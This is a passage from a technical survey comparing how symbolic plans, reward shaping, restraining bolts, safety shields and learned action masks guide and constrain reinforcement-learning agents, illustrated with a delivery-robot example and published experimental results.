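The main experiment of Schubert and colleagues used a simulated robot that pushes a box across a table with a small sphere. The table measures 3 by 3 units, the sphere moves at most 0.1 per time step in any direction, and in 10% of the steps it moves at random. The robot has to bring the box within 0.1 of a target. It received a plan in the form of a sequence of $L$ states, which the researchers had drawn by hand for a world without noise. The robot could not follow the plan exactly, so they turned it into a reward:

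$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k(s)+1}{L}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $k(s)$ is the index of the plan state nearest to $s$, counting from 0, $d$ is the distance from $s$ to that state, and $\sigma$ is 0.2. The reward grows as the robot advances along the plan and shrinks as it strays. About halfway along the plan, it is 0.25 if the robot is exactly on the path and 0.15 if the robot is 0.2 away. It never exceeds 0.5, while the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

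The researchers trained 40 agents per method with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which one neural network chooses continuous actions and another estimates their value. An agent counted as consistently successful if the box ended within 0.1 of the target on average over 30 test episodes. With the new reward, some agents reached this standard after about 300 episodes, or 45,000 moves. With a potential-based reward built from the same function, or with no shaping, no agent reached it within 1,500 episodes.

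Results were similar in other pushing tasks and in two tasks where the robot picked up a disk and put it down elsewhere. In one easier pushing task, only one of 40 agents succeeded with the potential-based reward, while most succeeded with the new one. When the researchers replaced DDPG with PPO, the new reward had a slight advantage in a simple task and a large advantage in a harder one.

The size of the potential may explain part of this gap. Schubert and colleagues multiplied $\Phi$ by 50 in the potential-based version to give both rewards a similar scale, and they report that this worked robustly. The potential at the end of the plan is then 25. With their discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays at the goal receives $1 + 0.9 \times 25 - 25 = -1.5$ per move, while an agent that stands still where the potential is near zero receives about 0. According to Müller and Kudenko's later analysis,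 a learner whose value estimates start near zero would at first learn to leave the goal. A smaller multiplier or an offset might have narrowed the gap, but nobody has reported this comparison for these tasks.

In the experiment, rewards outside the goal go up to 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the simple condition for $\gamma$ holds only if the robot can finish within seven moves. Most pushes across such a table will take longer. A second condition covers rewards that rise in levels, each $1/\Delta$ times the one before. If the agent can always reach the next level within $w$ moves, then $\gamma > \Delta^{1/(w-1)}$ is enough, and any discount factor works if $w$ is 1. The plan reward rises gradually, so it is similar to this case but not identical. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the robot cannot make steady progress along the plan, for example because the plan is wrong. Schubert and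 colleagues warn that a plan that is wrong as a whole may mislead the agent.

*Learning to Execute* (2021) extends the method from one plan to many by training a single policy that takes a plan as part of its input. It keeps the upper limit of 0.5 on the shaping reward.

### Paying for planned steps in order

*Learning from Less* gives up the guarantee without replacing it. Its method, Dylan, uses a symbolic planner whose facts have truth values between 0 and 1 instead of being either true or false. The planner multiplies these values when a rule requires several facts at once, and takes a smooth maximum when any one of several facts is enough. This lets it estimate how likely each plan is to reach the goal and select the most promising one.

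The agent then receives an extra reward each time it completes the next step of this plan:

$$r_{\text{plan}} = \max\left(\lambda - \frac{\text{moves taken so far}}{\text{moves allowed}},\; 0\right)$$

The designer chooses $\lambda$. Each step pays only once and only in the planned order, and the payment shrinks with time.

This rule prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but it can change the optimal policy. Suppose the delivery robot's plan is to enter the lobby and then reach the goal, with $\lambda = 0.3$ and 100 moves allowed. On the permitted route, the robot earns a bonus of 0.25 for entering the lobby on its fifth move and 0.20 for reaching the goal on its tenth, in addition to the ordinary reward. After discounting, these bonuses raise the route's value from 0.630 to 0.960. The corridor's value stays at 0.857 because a robot that skips the lobby earns no bonus.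 The permitted route is therefore the best one, as it would be for any $\lambda$ above about 0.23.

The same reward can do harm if the plan is poor. The permitted eight-move route that was left out of the plan is worth 0.698. If that route bypasses the lobby, a robot trained with Dylan would earn more reward by taking the ten-move route, although its owners would prefer the shorter one.

An adaptive version of Dylan adds a small penalty to every move, which is smaller when the agent is close to completing a likely plan. It subtracts a constant to keep this term negative, because a positive reward on every move could make the agent put off finishing. A negative reward on every move can also change the best policy in a task that ends, because it makes ending the episode early more attractive.

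The experiments used customised versions of DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent can either go through an open blue door or fetch a red key and unlock a red door. The large language model GPT-4o drafted the rules, people corrected them, and the environment supplied the symbolic state directly. In a 12×12 grid, both PPO and A2C learned faster with Dylan's rewards. In a 16×16 grid, PPO converged only with these rewards. The adaptive version learned slightly faster than the basic one in an 8×8 grid. Each result is an average over only three runs.

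These results show that the planning knowledge helped, but not that giving up invariance was worthwhile. The paper compares Dylan only with learners that had no planning knowledge, so a potential based on the same plan might have worked just as well.

Dylan's planner can also combine skills the agent already has, without extra rewards. In a version of the task where the blue door leads to a trap, the planner reached the goal safely in 98.2% of attempts, compared with 42% for PPO and 41.2% for A2C. PPO and A2C were trained only to reach the goal, so the gap shows the benefit of telling the agent about the trap more than any weakness in how they learn.

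### Learning within a set of plans

Leonetti and colleagues limit the agent's choices instead of changing the reward. Their method, DARLING (Domain Approximation for Reinforcement Learning), uses a planner to find many plans, combines them into a set of permitted actions for each state, and lets the agent learn which of these actions are best.

The planner first finds the length $l$ of the shortest plan and then generates every plan with at most $\mu l$ actions, where the designer chooses $\mu$. Longer plans are included because the planner compares plans only by their number of actions, and a plan with more actions may work better in practice. Leonetti and colleagues used $\mu = 1.5$ throughout.

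Many of the longer plans contain useless actions. A plan is redundant if removing a run of consecutive actions leaves a valid plan. For example, if *aaaa* reaches the goal, then *aaabdca* is redundant, because removing *bdc* leaves *aaaa*. Checking every cut is slow, so the program first discards plans that visit the same state twice. In each remaining plan, it finds the first action that departs from the plans it has already accepted and tries only the cuts that include that action. In 1,000 tests on a 50×50 grid, this took 2.21 seconds on average instead of 3.93 and kept the same number of plans as the full check.

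Finally, the program merges the remaining plans. An action is permitted in a state if at least one of these plans uses it there, so the agent can switch between plans in any state they share. If an action has an unexpected result and the agent reaches a state with no permitted actions, the planner makes new plans from that state and adds their actions to the permitted ones.

#### A door that is sometimes closed

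The grid example has 20×20 cells. The goal is ten moves north of the start, behind a door, and the only plan of length 10 goes straight through the door. No plans have length 11, but 71 have length 12. Going round the wall to the west avoids the door and takes 12 moves. With $\mu = 1.5$, the planner allows plans of up to 15 moves, which includes this detour, but any $\mu$ below 1.2 would have excluded it. After filtering and merging, the agent can reach 53 of the 400 cells and choose among 106 of the original 1,526 actions.

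The planner's model represented the door as open and left out the cost of entering different cells. In the actual task, the door was always closed at first, and the probability that it was closed fell steadily to zero over 600 episodes. The detour was the best route until episode 200, and going through the door was best after that.

The DARLING agent learned the detour quickly and switched to the door at around episode 400. An unrestricted agent with the same learning algorithm also learned the detour, but it had not switched when the experiment ended at episode 800. It also earned much lower rewards early on, averaging about −2,250 over the first five episodes, compared with about −100 for the DARLING agent.

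The restricted DARLING agent noticed the change because of the actions it was permitted. To test the door, the unrestricted agent had to make eight exploratory moves north in a row, even though its estimates favored other moves. It explored on 20% of its moves and had three possible directions along the wall, so each attempt had about a 1 in 2.6 billion chance of success while its estimates stayed the same. The DARLING agent could not turn back south, so a single exploratory move north committed it to reaching the door, and in this case the restriction helped it find the best policy.

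Limiting the agent to plans within a threshold would not help if the threshold excluded the best route. In the delivery task, if the model included the corridor, the shortest plan would have four moves. With $\mu = 1.5$, the planner would consider plans of up to six moves and exclude the permitted route of ten. Leonetti and colleagues show that errors in the model's costs and probabilities don't affect the result, provided that the best actions are still in plans within the threshold. But the designer can't be sure that they are without knowing the real values.

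#### Two weeks in an office

The researchers then tested DARLING in a simulated office building, where the robot had to reach a room while they opened and closed doors. An unrestricted learner could not finish even the first of three phases in a 48-hour run, because it could approach more than 20 doors from any corridor. DARLING found the best route in every phase of all ten runs, and each run took about 14 hours.

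The final test ran on a real robot at the University of Texas at Austin for about two weeks, three to five hours a day. The robot could not open doors and had to ask passers-by for help. It had one navigation task and two tasks that involved finding a particular person, either by searching rooms or by asking others. Leonetti and colleagues compared it with a robot that used the same model only for planning.

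| Task | Planning only | DARLING |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a room | Sometimes waited at a closed door until the 15-minute limit | Never reached the limit, and changed to another door after 36 episodes |
| Find person A | Just under 10 minutes on average | About 2 minutes, after some 40 episodes of learning |
| Find person B | Failed in most episodes | About 2 minutes, after some 60 episodes of learning |

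In the third task, the robot learned something the model did not contain. Person B was often out or had the door closed, but person A was usually in and willing to answer, so the robot learned to go to A's office and ask where B was.

These results are good evidence for combining learning with planning, but weaker evidence against reward shaping, because no experiment included a shaped learner. Leonetti and colleagues also did not test an unrestricted learner on the real robot, because it had already failed in the simulation. They acknowledge that they could not tell whether DARLING had lost the best policy in the office, because no method could find that policy for comparison. The robot's users would probably value a good route in two minutes more than the possibility of a better one after months of training.

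A softer alternative makes recommended actions more likely without forbidding the others. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* does this with rules learned from easier versions of a task and reports faster learning than plain PPO, even when the rules are imperfect.

### Plans as subtasks

DARLING's planner and learner use the same actions. In hierarchical learning, each planned action instead becomes a subtask with its own learned policy, usually called an option. For example, *get coffee* becomes an option that ends when the robot has coffee.

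Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what this structure costs. They call a policy hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward among all policies that the structure allows. The more the structure excludes, the worse this policy can be. If $V$ is the value of the best policy of each kind from a given starting state, then

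$$V_{\text{any actions}} \ge V_{\text{any options}} \ge V_{\text{partial-order plan}} \ge V_{\text{fixed plan}}$$

A partial-order plan fixes only the orderings that matter, such as getting the coffee before delivering it, and leaves the rest to the learner.

This ordering assumes that the symbolic model is consistent with the environment, meaning that once the agent has learned an option perfectly, the option always finishes and has exactly the effects the model specifies. Under the same assumption, and with suitable rewards, the best policy for a fixed plan still always reaches the goal, though it may take longer than necessary.

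They trained agents on four office tasks in turn, with 5 million steps for each. The hierarchical agents kept their options from one task to the next. The results for the last task were:

| Method | Training steps | Quality of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order plan | 70,000 | Typically 10 moves longer than optimal |
| Free choice of options | At least 1,800,000 | Similar at that point, later about 5 moves longer than optimal |
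| Q-learning | 3,850,000 | Optimal |

The restricted agent therefore needed about ten more moves per task but saved more than 3.7 million training steps. That saving doesn't account for the 15 million steps it had spent practising its options in the first three tasks, which Q-learning had not done. The early practice can be worthwhile for a robot that performs many related tasks, but for a single task it could take more steps than it saves.

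The second environment was a crafting game in which the model was not fully consistent. If the agent carries wood across a cell with a tool bench, the wood turns into a plank, even if the agent still needs it as wood. Agents with a fixed plan soon produced reasonable results, but those with a partial-order plan did no better than agents with a free choice of options. Illanes and colleagues then added a monitor that works backwards from the goal to find the conditions each remaining part of the plan requires. After an unexpected event, the agent can skip steps it no longer needs or repeat steps the event has undone. This greatly improved the agents with partial-order plans, although they still did not converge to good policies.

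Illanes and colleagues also tested Grześ and Kudenko's plan-based shaping in the same environments. It made no noticeable difference in the office and little in the crafting game. This is the most direct evidence that restricting choices can work better than shaping with the same kind of knowledge. But they used the linear potential, and every move in the office gave a reward of −1. Müller and Kudenko later found that shaping helped under such a penalty only if an offset cancelled the penalty, so a better potential might have helped more.

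In *Empowering Generalization for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Symbolic Planning*, Yang, Das and colleagues (2025) restrict the learner further. Their system, PEARL, does not learn to choose options. The agent pursues the planner's subgoals in the planned order and earns a reward for each. Two neural networks, trained in advance on 500,000 images, translate between the game's screen and the symbolic states, so nobody has to write the abstraction map by hand.

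In the first rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, PEARL reached an average reward of 800 in about 20,000 episodes and learned faster than two other hierarchical methods, both of which learn to choose their subgoals. It also worked on objects of a different colour without further training. But the agent can't correct a poor order of subgoals, because only the planner sets the order.

### Improving the plan with what the agent learns

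If the planner knew how much reward each step had actually earned, it could find better plans. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2018), in *PEORL*, built a system that passes this information back. The agent carries out a plan as a sequence of options and estimates a value $\rho$ for each step, based on the average reward that it earns there. The quality of a plan $\Pi$ is the sum of these values:

$$\text{quality}(\Pi) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\Pi} \rho(s,a)$$

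The program then adds the learned values to the planner's model, and the planner searches for a plan of higher quality than the last one. Steps the agent has never tried start with a very high value, so the planner tends to include them, and the agent learns their actual value. The process stops when the planner can't find a better plan. DARLING also learns from the rewards, but it never passes what it learns about them to its planner.

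Yang and colleagues tested PEORL on a taxi task in a 5×5 grid. Each move earns a reward of −1, a correct delivery earns 20, and picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place earns −10. In the basic version, the shortest plans are the best ones, so planning alone did best from the start. PEORL tried longer plans and returned to the shortest after about 1,000 episodes. It never received the −10 penalty, because its symbolic model ruled out improper actions.

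In a second version, the taxi earned a reward of 30 if it had passed through a certain cell on the way. The planner's model recorded whether the taxi had visited the cell, but not that the visit increased the reward. PEORL discovered the extra reward and changed its plans to include the cell. The planner without learning never went there, and neither Q-learning nor a hierarchical learner with hand-made options learned to.

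A third test used a grid with cells that carried penalties and a door that opened only if the robot used the right amount of force. PEORL learned to avoid the cells with the largest penalties and to open the door reliably. It ended with the optimal plan in all of these tests, but the tests were small, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the method always converges to the best policy.

Feedback can correct facts as well as values. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, where the planner lacks information, it can assume the best outcome until the monitor corrects it. This resembles DARLING's assumption that doors are open, except that the correction becomes part of the model. PEARL's designers suggest that their learner could also reveal symbolic actions with wrong preconditions or effects, but they have not tested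 this.

A planner that learns from rewards does not learn about constraints the rewards leave out. Suppose the delivery robot's model included both the corridor and the lobby. After some experience, PEORL would assign the corridor a higher quality than the lobby, because the corridor route takes fewer moves and the reward does not reflect the prohibition.

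## Can an added reward make a learner safe, or must unsafe actions be removed?

If an added reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, any unsafe optimal policy remains optimal. For the delivery robot, the corridor keeps its lead of 0.227 over the permitted route under every valid potential. A good potential may guide the robot through the lobby early in training, but if the robot converges, it will still end up in the corridor. To make the permitted route optimal, the designer has to give up policy invariance and change the task.

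### Choosing a penalty

The obvious change is a penalty. Suppose the robot trips a sensor on its second move along the corridor and loses $p$. Discounting reduces this loss to $0.95p$ at the starting cell, so the permitted route is better if

$$0.95^3 - 0.95\,p < 0.95^9$$

which means that $p$ must exceed $0.227/0.95 = 0.239$.

This is enough for a robot that always follows the optimal policy. But a robot that has stepped into the first cell of the corridor, perhaps while exploring, is three moves from the goal if it goes on and eleven if it turns back. Going on is worth $0.903 - p$ and turning back is worth 0.599, so it turns back only if the penalty $p$ exceeds 0.304. With a penalty of 0.25, the optimal policy avoids the corridor from the starting cell but continues through it if the robot has already stepped in.

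Both thresholds depend on quantities that the designer usually doesn't know before training. The first threshold would be 2.39 if a delivery earned 10 instead of 1, and 0.505 if building work lengthened the permitted route to 20 moves. Calculating the thresholds requires the rewards and transition probabilities, and people often use model-free learning because nobody has written these down.

A very large penalty avoids the calculation but can stop the robot from doing its task. Suppose the permitted route passes close to the corridor and the robot's wheels slip into it on one trip in 100. A penalty of 1,000 then lowers the average discounted return by more than 6 per trip, while a delivery adds less than 1, so the best policy is to stay in the depot. Some algorithms instead adjust the penalty during training. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, raises it while the agent's breaches exceed a set limit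 and lowers it when they fall below that limit. This avoids having to guess the penalty, but the algorithm relies on breaches during training to find it.

No penalty prevents breaches during learning. The robot learns that entering the corridor is penalized only by entering it, and random exploration repeatedly makes it enter again. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it steps into the corridor from its starting cell about 250 times in 10,000 trips, even after its Q-values have become exact.

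### Restraining bolts

Many rules concern a sequence of events rather than a single move, and linear temporal logic can express them. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, so that $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ always holds, $\mathbf{F}\,p$ that it holds eventually, $\mathbf{X}\,p$ that it holds at the next step, and $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ that $p$ holds until $q$ does. The delivery robot's rule is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{corridor}$. A program can translate such a formula into a finite automaton, a machine that updates its state with each observation and so tracks whether the rule still holds and what remains to be done.

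*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses such automata to reward the agent. A restraining bolt, named after a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do, is a separate program with its own sensors. It gives the agent a reward when the formula is satisfied. It also gives the agent the automaton's current state, which the agent needs to behave differently at different stages of the rule.

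One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot perceives only its own position and the locations of people and items, so by itself it learns to bring anything to anyone by the shortest path. The rule is to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt can identify the guests and records their ages and what each has received. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute of computing. In the video game Breakout, two agents learned with the same bolt to clear the bricks from left to right, although one could only bounce the ball and the other could also shoot.

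De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning with a bolt reduces to learning in an ordinary MDP whose states combine the agent's own observations with the states of the automata. The agent never needs access to the guests' ages. The proof assumes that, given the agent's observations and the automata's states, the hidden features don't affect what happens next.

This arrangement suits an authority that wants to influence an agent it cannot inspect or modify. De Giacomo and colleagues treat the agent as a black box, and choosing the bolt's rewards requires knowing only the rough size of the agent's own rewards. But that may not be enough. If a bolt gives the delivery robot a bonus on arrival for never having entered the corridor, the bonus has to exceed $0.857/0.630 - 1 = 0.360$, a threshold that again depends on the lengths of the two routes. And a robot that has strayed into the corridor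 has already lost the bonus, so it has no reason to turn back. In the experiments, the simulator ended an episode once the agent could no longer satisfy the rule.

De Giacomo and colleagues state that they do not guarantee that the agent obeys the rule during or after training. A designer may ask for something the agent cannot do, in which case the agent earns as much reward as it can. They assume that the agent learns in a simulator, where breaking the rule does no harm. Checking that the final policy obeys the rule would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the features in the rule, and their method does not use one.

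### Building a shield

With such a model, a designer can remove the unsafe actions altogether. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a safety specification and a rough model of the environment to compute a shield before training starts. The model doesn't need to include rewards or exact probabilities.

The specification must be a rule that can only be broken at a definite moment, such as "Never enter the corridor." "Eventually reach the goal" doesn't qualify, because a robot that has not arrived yet might still do so. The automaton for the corridor rule has one safe state and one error state, but other rules need more memory. In one experiment, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton has to count the steps.

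Next, the designer chooses labels for the states of the environment, much like a planner's abstraction map, and writes a second automaton that describes which labels can follow a given label after each action. This abstract model must include every event that can happen, though it may also include events that never do.

The two automata together form a safety game. In each round, the environment picks any label that the abstract model allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if the specification's automaton reaches its error state. Because the environment plays as an opponent, the system must avoid unlikely accidents as well as likely ones.

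To solve the game, a program starts with the set $F$ of safe game states and repeatedly discards those from which the environment can force the play out of the set:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{g \in W_k : \text{for every label } l \text{ some action } a \text{ gives } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_k\}$$

Here $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the game state that follows $g$. When no more states can be removed, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in $W$.

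The repetition matters when danger is more than one move ahead. For example, the delivery robot's map could also have a one-way ramp leading from the depot down into the corridor. No rule forbids the ramp, but every action on it takes the robot further down.

| Place | Where the robot can go next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Corridor, depot, goal | Discarded at the start, because being there is a breach |
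| Ramp | Corridor | Discarded in the next round, because every action leads to the corridor |
| Depot | Depot, lobby, ramp, corridor | Kept, because the robot can stay or go to the lobby |
| Lobby | Lobby, depot, goal | Kept |
| Goal | Episode ends | Kept |

The shield therefore blocks both the corridor and the ramp. A program that only checked whether the next place is forbidden would let the robot onto the ramp, where it would have no safe action left.

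The labels must also be fine enough to separate cells where an action is safe from cells where it is not. If the whole depot has a single label, then in the model, moving north from any cell in the depot might lead onto the ramp, so the shield would forbid moving north throughout the depot, even where it is harmless. Giving the cells next to the ramp a separate label avoids this.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate looking ahead with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litres a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its position for three seconds to limit wear. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. They computed this limit from the rules by solving a game with 602 states,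 which took less than a second.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can check the action the agent has chosen and replace it if necessary. If the shield replaces the action, the agent must also record a reward for the action it chose but did not carry out. Recording a penalty teaches the agent to avoid that action but does not ensure that the final policy avoids it. If the agent instead records the reward of the replacement, it may keep choosing the unsafe action indefinitely. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

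If the model is right, the agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards. The shield also interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a breach whatever the agent did next. The environment and the shield together still form an MDP, so a learner that converges in ordinary MDPs still converges, provided it can observe the shield's state where the rule needs memory. This removes the earlier conflict between convergence and safety for Q-learning, because the robot has to keep trying every permitted move but no longer has to keep entering the corridor. It converges to the permitted route at 0.630, which is 0.227 less than it could get without the rule.

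### Blocking compared with penalising

In a 9×9 grid with walls and four bombs, Alshiekh and colleagues had a robot visit coloured regions in a fixed order. They compared a Q-learner with a shield, one with a large penalty for unsafe actions, and one with neither. The shielded learner ranked up to three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only the penalised learner failed to reach the maximum reward. The shielded learner also learned fastest, partly because it could update several Q-values at once. In a driving simulation, a deep Q-network without a shield was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded one never crashed. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all safety breaches and left the score about the same.

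In the grid and driving tasks, the ordinary reward already penalized breaches, so an agent that stayed safe also scored well. The delivery robot, by contrast, earns less reward when it follows its rule.

Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, block actions with simpler rules that need no safety game. In a game where the player crosses a busy road, one rule blocks moving up if a car is close and directly above. They build these rules into $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, so that the agent picks its random actions only from the safe ones. Their "full guidance" version also checks actions the agent picks by Q-value and replaces unsafe ones with a random safe action. They tested both versions on a deep Q-network (DQN) in five games, with hand-written rules for each game. The table shows the highest reward each agent reached in 25,000 episodes.

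| Game | Plain DQN | Rules during exploration only | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

In four of these games, Nikonova and colleagues compared blocking only with the game's usual rewards. The exception is Crossroad, where the usual rewards are 1 for crossing and −1 for a collision, so even the plain DQN learned from a penalty, and it still almost always collided. They also ran a test in Crossroad in which only one agent received the penalty and the others earned 1 for crossing and 0 otherwise. The penalised agent did no better than the plain DQN without a penalty or the guided agents. This agrees with the 9×9 grid result, but both tasks are small and few penalty sizes were tried, so a well-chosen penalty might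 still have worked.

The rules reduced deaths in all five games but did not eliminate them. Nikonova and colleagues attribute the remaining deaths to the rules covering only the next step. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player has to plan several steps ahead to avoid positions where death is inevitable, which are equivalent to the ramp. When no safe action is left, their program picks an action at random.

### When no action is entirely safe

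A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a breach, however improbable. If the delivery robot's wheels can slip anywhere near the corridor, the shield may block almost everything the robot can do. Researchers have therefore built shields that enforce rules such as "the probability of ever entering the corridor must stay below 10%".

An early design, the $\delta$-shield, blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that this guarantees nothing about the total risk, because small risks add up. Suppose a shortcut near the corridor carries a 5% risk of slipping in and the limit is 10%. A shield that checks each step separately may permit three such shortcuts in a row, for a total risk of $1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%$.

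Heck and colleagues prove that when the limit on the probability of disaster is strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their proof uses an agent that reaches one of two junctions with equal probability. Each junction has one harmless action and one disastrous one, and the limit is 50%. A policy that chooses disaster at only one junction is within the limit, whichever junction it is. A shield that leaves both such policies unchanged must permit disaster at both junctions, so it also permits a policy that chooses disaster at both and fails every time. The shield cannot distinguish these policies because each run reaches only one junction.

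A probabilistic shield must therefore assume something about the junction that the agent did not reach. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken so far,

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl[Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr]$$

and restricts the agent to the safest actions once this would exceed the allowance. Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable probability of disaster, and $Q_{\min}$ is that probability after the agent's choice $d_k$. At either junction, choosing disaster adds $0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.5$, which is just within the allowance, so the optimistic shield lets through the policy that always fails. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other junction. It is safe, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions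 as a classical shield.

Heck and colleagues also define saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they permitted anything more. In the example, such a shield might permit disaster at the first junction only. They prove that a saturated shield always exists but give no direct algorithm for finding one. Instead, they start with the strictest shield and add choices one by one from a log of the agent's behaviour, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield permits still meets the limit. They can also do this while the agent runs, provided the shield changes only between episodes, because changing it during an episode can let unsafe policies through. The resulting shields were much more permissive than the safe alternatives, but building them can require large logs, and the order in which choices are added affects which behaviour the agent may keep.

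Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a different route. They add to each state a number $q$, the probability of disaster that the agent may still incur. With each action, the agent also chooses the allowance $\alpha(s')$ that it will have in each possible next state, subject to

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s') \le q \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

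where $\beta(s')$ is a close upper estimate of the lowest achievable probability of disaster from $s'$. At the two junctions, the agent could choose allowances of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, but not 1 and 1. The shield no longer has to guess what the agent would have done at the other junction, because the agent has committed itself in advance.

They prove that every policy learned this way stays within the limit during and after training, and that the best such policy approaches the best safe policy as the estimates $\beta$ become exact, provided some policy has a risk below the limit. In six test environments, PPO with this shield stayed within limits of 0.1% to 5%. The two comparison methods, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (which also trains against a safety cost), seemed to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a good reward in every environment. The largest test was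 a version of Pac-Man whose safety model had more than 100,000 states, even though it left out the coins, which do not affect safety.

The proof of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires the transition probabilities of everything relevant to safety, which is more than a classical shield needs. Other recent methods learn part of this knowledge. *ProSh* (2025) estimates risk with a neural network, the backup critic, so its guarantee depends on that network's accuracy. Its theory concentrates on deterministic environments, and it suggests a variable safety margin as future work, to protect the agent early in training when the critic is still inaccurate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues start from a shield that looks only one or a few steps ahead. They train a critic on the shield's one-step warnings to estimate whether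 a whole option, such as driving to the next junction, will end safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer than step-by-step shielding did, and task performance was about the same. The method would help with the ramp, but only after the critic has learned where ramps lead.

### What the guarantee depends on

A classical shield's guarantee depends on three conditions that no proof about the shield can establish. The first is that the specification correctly describes what is unsafe. If people also work in an annex and the specification covers only the corridor, the shield will let the robot into the annex.

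The abstract model must also cover everything that can happen. If workmen open a new door between the lobby and the corridor, the model still includes no move from the lobby to the corridor, so the shield permits the move that takes the robot through the door. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, an event that is impossible in the model counts as a win for the system, because the shield has to work only in environments that match the model. In their water-tank game, such an event leads to a state from which the system always wins and in which the shield permits every action. The mismatch is detectable, so a designer could have the robot stop at that point.

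Finally, the labels must be correct. If the robot's position estimate is off by one cell, the shield may apply the rules for the depot while the robot stands at the entrance to the corridor. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth argue in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* that designers should enforce hard constraints when the agent acts, instead of only penalising breaches in training, because a new rule then takes effect without retraining. They say such guarantees require a reliable link between symbols and observations. Without that link, a correct change to the rules may have no effect or the wrong effect.

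Mistakes in a shield are harder to recover from than mistakes in a potential. An agent with a misleading potential can still discover the best policy by experience. If a shield wrongly blocks a harmless door, the agent will never open it and never learn that it was harmless. If the shield wrongly lets the agent through a dangerous door, the agent may discover the danger only by doing damage, and a good reward on the other side would teach it to go through again.

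### Learning to read the symbols

A table can supply the labels for a robot on a grid, but if the robot uses a camera, somebody has to write a program that turns images into symbols or the robot has to learn to do it. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) have the agent learn this mapping while it learns its task. People still supply the preconditions of each action and the constraints that every symbolic state must satisfy.

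One task is Sudoku with images of handwritten digits. The precondition for writing a 1 in a cell is that its row and column contain no other 1. One constraint is that a cell cannot hold two numbers at once. Nobody tells the agent which digits an image shows. After each move, it learns only whether the board before or after the move broke a constraint.

A neural network reads the image and sets the parameters of a logical circuit, which then assigns a probability to each complete symbolic description $m$ of the board. Descriptions that break a constraint always get probability zero. Adding up the probabilities of the descriptions in which the precondition of action $a$ holds gives the estimated probability that the action is allowed:

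$$\hat P(a \mid s) = \sum_{m \,\models\, \mathrm{pre}(a)} \Pr(m \mid s)$$

Training pushes this number towards 0 if the move caused a breach and towards 1 if it didn't. The network gradually learns to recognise digits from this single yes-or-no label for each move.

When the agent acts, the program takes the most likely description, sets to zero the probability of every action whose precondition fails, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If the policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask blocks the first, the others become 0.6 and 0.4. PPO then trains the masked policy as usual.

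Because the agent is given the preconditions, it can generalize from one mistake to related moves. In one test, Han and colleagues trained two agents on a single illegal move. PPO-Lagrangian made only that move less likely, while the masking method made four related moves less likely. When the researchers replaced the circuit with an ordinary neural network, learning became highly unstable.

The experiments covered 16 versions of four puzzles: Sudoku with and without images, graph colouring, and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The masked agents matched or exceeded the reward of every other method, and between 0.1% and 6.1% of their episodes contained a breach. PPO-Lagrangian had a breach in every episode on 13 of the 16 tasks. A method that learns softer masks, which make unsafe actions less likely instead of impossible, had breaches in 5.9% to 98.2% of episodes.

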